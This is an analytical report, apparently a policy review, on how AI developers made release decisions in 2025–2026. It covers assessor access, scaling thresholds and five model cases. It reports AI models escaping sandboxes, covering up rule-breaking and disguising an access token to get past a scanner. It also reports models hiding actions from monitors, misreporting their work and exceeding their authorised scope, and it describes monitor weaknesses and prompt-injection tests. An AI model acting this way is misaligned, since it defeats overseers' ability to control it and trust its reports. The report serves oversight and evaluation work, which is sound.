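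OpenAI's main answer is outside assessment. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work inside the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the assessors have limited access, and that in many cases OpenAI approves the team members and can choose which staff they speak to. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

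The terms for Apollo are better than the harshest criticism suggests. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish a finding based on talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

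Anthropic has strict independence rules for external reviewers. Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company, the trust must approve them, and they can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. But Anthropic requires a review only when the trust requests one, or when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the automated-research threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still make the decision, even if the review were highly critical.

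Developers can make a good case for being allowed to stop a release on their own authority, since their staff know the models best and can act fastest in an emergency. These advantages don't justify letting them approve a release. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether that argument is adequate.

### Thresholds under competition

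Before 2026, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. Its policy now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It will also delay if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and it hasn't matched them. If several companies are about equally advanced and one is careless, Anthropic makes no firm commitment to delay, although it says it would strongly consider pausing.

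The other two policies also take competitors into account. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Google DeepMind may judge that a release adds little risk if a similar model with weaker protections is already available.

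A developer can also weaken its rules without changing a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

Anthropic argues in its defence that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will be unable to do safety research on leading models. This is a serious argument, but every developer can use it at once, as with the claim that one more open model adds little risk. Anthropic's rules partly guard against this by requiring the company to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms.

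Some rules have become stricter despite competition. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower capability levels that trigger action earlier, and recommended stronger security for models at its critical levels for misuse. OpenAI proposed common thresholds on 30 November, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, so that careful companies wouldn't be at a commercial disadvantage. Developers would first have to show that they can monitor their systems well enough. This would solve much of the problem if all the leading developers joined, but under a voluntary standard, a company that stays out gains the most.

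### The burden on harmless agents

An agent that chooses music for a shop might run unsupervised for months, but the worst it could do is play a bad song. If a law required outside certification for every highly autonomous agent, the shop would have to pay for tests that protect nobody. Large companies could afford the tests more easily than small ones, so the rule might also reduce competition.

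This is a good objection to rules triggered by autonomy or generality alone. It is much weaker against rules that also consider what the agent can change and whether people can reverse those changes, as Singapore's framework does. The developers' policies also make some allowance for scale. Google DeepMind can skip its full assessment for low-risk releases to a small group of trusted testers, and Anthropic recommends that regulators spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

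A company could first ask whether the agent can spend money, change records that other people rely on, or reach systems it doesn't need. If it can do none of these, a short description of the agent and its permissions is probably enough. The shop would have to ask again if it gave its music agent a credit card to buy songs.

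## Release decisions taken in 2025 and 2026

The published policies leave much to judgement, so the best way to learn which evidence matters to a developer is to look at what it decided about a particular model. Five decisions are documented well enough to examine, four by OpenAI and one by Anthropic.

### ChatGPT agent and the biological precaution

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The agent could use a web browser, run commands in a terminal (a text window for controlling a computer) and read a user's files in services such as Google Drive. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card*, the company started with the controls it had built for Operator, its earlier browser agent, and added safeguards for new risks, including those from terminal access and from having more users.

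OpenAI also treated the agent as having reached its High threshold for biological and chemical risk, which it defines as the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It admitted that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. Fortune (2025) quotes a member of OpenAI's staff who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive protections. The agent would refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and other systems would flag suspicious requests for experts to review.

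*ChatGPT Agent*, a review on the blog AI Lab Watch, found that the agent performed much like earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had rated below the High threshold, so a jump in test scores probably doesn't explain the precaution. OpenAI may have become less willing to rely on inconclusive tests, or it may have thought that the new tools made the same knowledge more useful.

The review *ChatGPT Agent* also criticised OpenAI for showing no sign of having measured the agent's autonomy, which the company seemed to regard as the main ability that would call for safeguards against misalignment. This criticism is fair, because a list of the agent's tools doesn't measure its autonomy.

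### Claude Mythos Preview and its limited access

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. It offered the model only to a limited set of partners in a defensive cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model could find unknown flaws in software and exploit them by itself. The Project Glasswing programme therefore gave the people who maintain important software access to the model, so that they could repair flaws first. Its members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations, and Anthropic paid for their access. *Project Glasswing*, part of an outside set of notes on the model's system card, adds that partners could use the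 model only for cybersecurity.

Anthropic kept the release of Mythos Preview limited despite the model's good alignment results. According to *Overview*, from the same notes, it did better than all its predecessors on essentially every safety and alignment measure. Its rate of destructive actions was 0.8%, compared with 25% two generations earlier. But Anthropic argued that when a more capable model misbehaves, the consequences are more severe. The rate had fallen by a factor of about 31, so the expected damage would still rise if the average destructive action became more than about 31 times as harmful. A model that can break into well-protected software could cause that much more harm, but the rate of destructive actions can't show whether it would.

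Earlier versions of the model had also escaped from sandboxes (isolated environments for running programs), stolen login details and covered up their rule-breaking. These incidents supported the argument about severity, but *Overview* attributes the restriction to the model's hacking ability and adds that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require it. Anthropic deserves credit for going beyond its policy, but a company can lift a voluntary restriction whenever it likes.

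Anthropic has since widened access in steps. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, then offered a successor, Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted partners. Mythos 5 was later unavailable for a time. Anthropic restored it for some US organisations after the US government approved this and lifted export controls. By November 2026, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to check for misuse.

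Other customers can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos with safeguards that block or limit risky work. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards. Anthropic now restricts certain uses of its most capable model instead of withholding it from the public. The safety of the general release therefore depends on the safeguards, because anyone who got past them would have Mythos.

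### The long-horizon model that OpenAI paused

In 2026, OpenAI stopped internal use of an agent, a step that attracts less publicity than cancelling a product. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the agent as a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. It had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known mathematical claim. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use by its staff, and the model then misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

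In one internal evaluation, the model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack. The contest's instructions were to submit code publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its entry. Earlier models had given up on that step. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

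In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them when its program ran. It openly explained that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

Persistence makes a model riskier even if it is no better at hacking. If each attempt to get around a restriction independently has a 1% chance of working, a model that stops after five attempts will succeed about 5% of the time, and one that makes 200 attempts about 87% of the time. A test that ends early could therefore make a persistent model look almost as safe as one that stops after a few attempts.

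OpenAI paused internal use and made several changes:

- It built new evaluations from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, because its models had become worse at this as their work went on.
- It added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and alert the user.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

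OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on the machine, and it failed only because it timed out. An outside reviewer might have rated that command more serious.

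OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, which had been running in an evaluation with the monitors off. Restoring access with monitoring was reasonable, but only for uses the monitoring covered.

### GPT-6 Astra and its restricted hacking functions

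The Hugging Face attack delayed GPT-6 Astra, although Astra had no part in it. *Path to Astra* (2026) says OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it tightened its network controls and monitoring. OpenAI held back larger runs for future versions of Astra even longer. A large run restarted on 28 August under stricter requirements, but some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

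On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached the company's Critical threshold, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra met it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the training data might have contained some of those flaws, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious ones disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws.

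Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that let it run commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it gave an ordinary user's account full control. These tests were more relevant than the perfect benchmark score because the Critical threshold concerns new attacks on well-protected systems.

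OpenAI still released the model because it judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At first, only a small group of testers got the most advanced hacking functions, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The generally available version would refuse such work. In tests with prompts designed to trick it into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. Because Astra did not refuse every request, OpenAI also relied on separate classifiers and stricter treatment of risky accounts.

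Several new alignment tests drew directly on the Hugging Face attack, in which agents had organised themselves on a message board. In one, OpenAI gave models a browsing task and a simulated message board whose posts urged them to reveal private information or approve improper access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none. OpenAI then used the improvement on such tests to help justify a release.

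OpenAI published three different figures for one of these tests. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts the rate at which Sol went beyond its authorised target at 48%, while the system card gives 55.4% and *Path to Astra* gives 56%. The three may define an attack slightly differently, and all of them give Astra's rate as zero. OpenAI should still explain why the figures differ, because it cites the test as a reason for releasing Astra.

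The newsletter Transformer read the system card much less favourably, because Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models and very aware of being tested. OpenAI disclosed both problems and released the model anyway. It also extended its misalignment monitoring from its own staff to customers, which gives them some protection if the alignment results were too optimistic. But that monitoring relies partly on Astra's written reasoning, which the model can partly control.

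Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the monitoring could also mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. An invoice agent that works overnight could therefore stop halfway through a batch of payments, and the company would need a safe way to restart it.

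### GPT-6.1 Astra and the cancelled release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced in late September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work.

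GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less human help. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that it was better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's name for stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permissions and having it push through obstacles. The long-horizon model had the same trade-off, since its persistence helped it both solve a mathematical problem and escape from a sandbox.

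The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but that the original news report didn't name the evaluations. Without their names, the scores or the pass mark, an outsider can't tell whether the model failed narrowly or badly.

Still, OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence from the five cases that alignment tests can stop a release. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had cited the same kinds of evidence, from tests of scope and deception, in favour of releasing GPT-6 Astra. If a developer released every model it tested, outsiders could reasonably suspect that the tests made no difference.

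OpenAI cancelled the model but hoped to use its base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. On 17 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both models are at the Critical level for hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the company's first public model at the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI responded to these risks with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

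Stricter filters for dangerous requests wouldn't stop an agent from misreporting its own work. A company considering GPT-6.2 Astra should ask OpenAI how the model did on the two evaluations its predecessor failed.

### The September pause and the restart

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access and query a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other use with tools for its most capable models, which stopped much of its research. About a week later, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public. OpenAI described the cancellation as a separate matter.

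OpenAI paused frontier AI model training for 11 days. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, during the pause teams of agents tried to break out of its research environments, and found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It now blocks internet access during this training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

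OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A difficult route could still exist, and the difficulty may not deter a model that will keep trying for an hour. METR and Redwood Research also reported in October that an earlier review had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

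### The evidence behind each outcome

| | ChatGPT agent | Mythos Preview | Long-horizon model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | New tools and more users | Found and exploited flaws alone | Designed for long unattended work | Could hack without step-by-step guidance | Completed more of its tasks, but sometimes without asking |
| Generality | Could use many kinds of data and software | Broadly better than Claude Opus 4.6 | Described as general-purpose | High scores in many fields | Better at writing and complex tasks |
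| Dangerous-capability evidence | Left doubt about biology, so OpenAI added safeguards | Strong hacking ability led to limited access | Not a stated reason | Critical hacking ability led to restrictions | Not a stated reason |
| Alignment evidence | Not a stated reason | Better than earlier models, but access stayed limited | Early tests missed the failures | Better than Sol, which supported release | Worse than its predecessor, which stopped release |
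| Incidents | Not a stated reason | Escapes by earlier versions | Led to the pause | Hugging Face attack led to delay and new tests | Not a stated reason |
| Related models | Reused Operator's controls | Findings to guide later releases | Earlier models gave up sooner | Delays also covered future versions | Base model kept for later use |
| Outcome | Released with High safeguards | Vetted partners only | Paused, then restored with monitoring | Released with restricted hacking functions | Not released |

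Developers responded to evidence of a dangerous ability by restricting who could use it or for what. OpenAI went further when it found evidence that two models had exceeded their limits, and it stopped using one and cancelled the release of the other. The difference makes sense because a developer can block requests about biological weapons or keep hacking functions for vetted customers, but can't easily block a tendency to ignore limits, which might show up in any task. The pattern comes from only five cases, but it suggests that buyers should take a model's known tendency to exceed its limits at least as seriously as a high score on a hacking test.

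Some evidence appeared prominently in the documents without clearly affecting the outcome. Mythos Preview wasn't generally released despite its better alignment scores, while Astra was, even though it showed awareness of being tested. OpenAI used Astra's high scores on science and office benchmarks to advertise it, but not to argue that it was safe.

Formal thresholds explain less about these decisions than one might expect from the companies' policies. They mattered most for ChatGPT agent and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released with extra safeguards. When OpenAI paused or withheld models, it cited observed failures and a general standard for safety and alignment. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though its policy did not require it to. The companies could therefore be stricter than their rules, but outsiders have no published pass mark for checking whether they will be equally strict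 next time.

### Agency and generality as published reasons

None of the five published reasons relied on a grade for agency or a score for generality. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking comes closest. A model meets the threshold if it can develop working attacks of every severity on many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention", which requires autonomy. A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a high-level goal, which requires the ability to turn a complex goal into a series of actions.

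For hacking, a threshold like this is more useful than a general grade because it specifies what the model can do alone and to which targets, but it covers only that field. OpenAI also cited Astra's "ability to act autonomously" as a reason for requiring safeguards on internal use, but gave no measurement of autonomy with it. Readers can't tell from the phrase how much less autonomous a model would have to be for OpenAI to relax those safeguards.

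A measured profile might have helped most with the long-horizon model, which OpenAI had designed to work for much longer than earlier models. If a formal rule had required new tests after any large increase in unattended working time, and required them to run for that longer time, the tests might have exposed the model's persistence before staff began using it. OpenAI later reached a similar conclusion and recommended that evaluations match the length of real tasks.

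Claims about generality had even less influence. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Their decision would not have changed Astra's safeguards, which OpenAI based on what the model could do in particular fields and how it behaved in tests.

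### Related models and later variants

The developers considered related models, but none gave dependence on another model as the main reason for a decision. Anthropic planned to use its findings on Mythos Preview when releasing later models, and it now sells one model under two names with different safeguards. OpenAI applied its stricter internal controls to all work with tools that used Astra models, including future versions still in training. This was sensible because a weakness in the models' shared training could have affected all of them.

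OpenAI published its system card for Astra on 3 September and added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. A week later, it added another on dots, a line of always-on agents that run on Astra, so copies of the card saved before then do not cover them. OpenAI was right to document dots separately, because an always-on agent gives the same model more time to act without a new request.

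OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but IBTimes UK compares the prices and performance of GPT-6.2 Sol with those of an earlier GPT-6.1 Sol. The shared version number doesn't establish that Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had the same base model or training. Customers using GPT-6.1 Sol would still have had good reason to ask whether it had Astra's problems with scope and honesty.

Variants made by customers get less attention. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had criticised the company's revised Preparedness Framework because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. OpenAI might still test a particular variant under the framework, but Adler's concern was reasonable because fine-tuning can easily weaken a model's safeguards.

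### The decisions that outsiders can't see

Four of these five decisions came from one company, and all five concerned models that were near the frontier at the time. They are therefore a poor guide to what smaller developers do, or to how a company would treat an ordinary business agent. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one kind of evidence.

The developers also supplied nearly all the reasons for their decisions. Journalists reported the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI's head of safety systems gave the explanation. A company might delay a model because it is unsafe, expensive to run or less useful than expected, and it has an incentive to emphasise whichever reason makes it look most responsible. Internal records of who objected, what options they considered and which result changed their minds would be much better evidence.

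The record probably also leaves out many of the most informative cases. Outsiders may never learn that an agent existed if its developer quietly dropped it after a bad test, and managers who overrule a warning have little reason to publicise it if nothing goes wrong. Public announcements therefore can't show how often a bad result stops a release. To estimate that, an auditor would need a list of every model that reached a release review, including unannounced ones.
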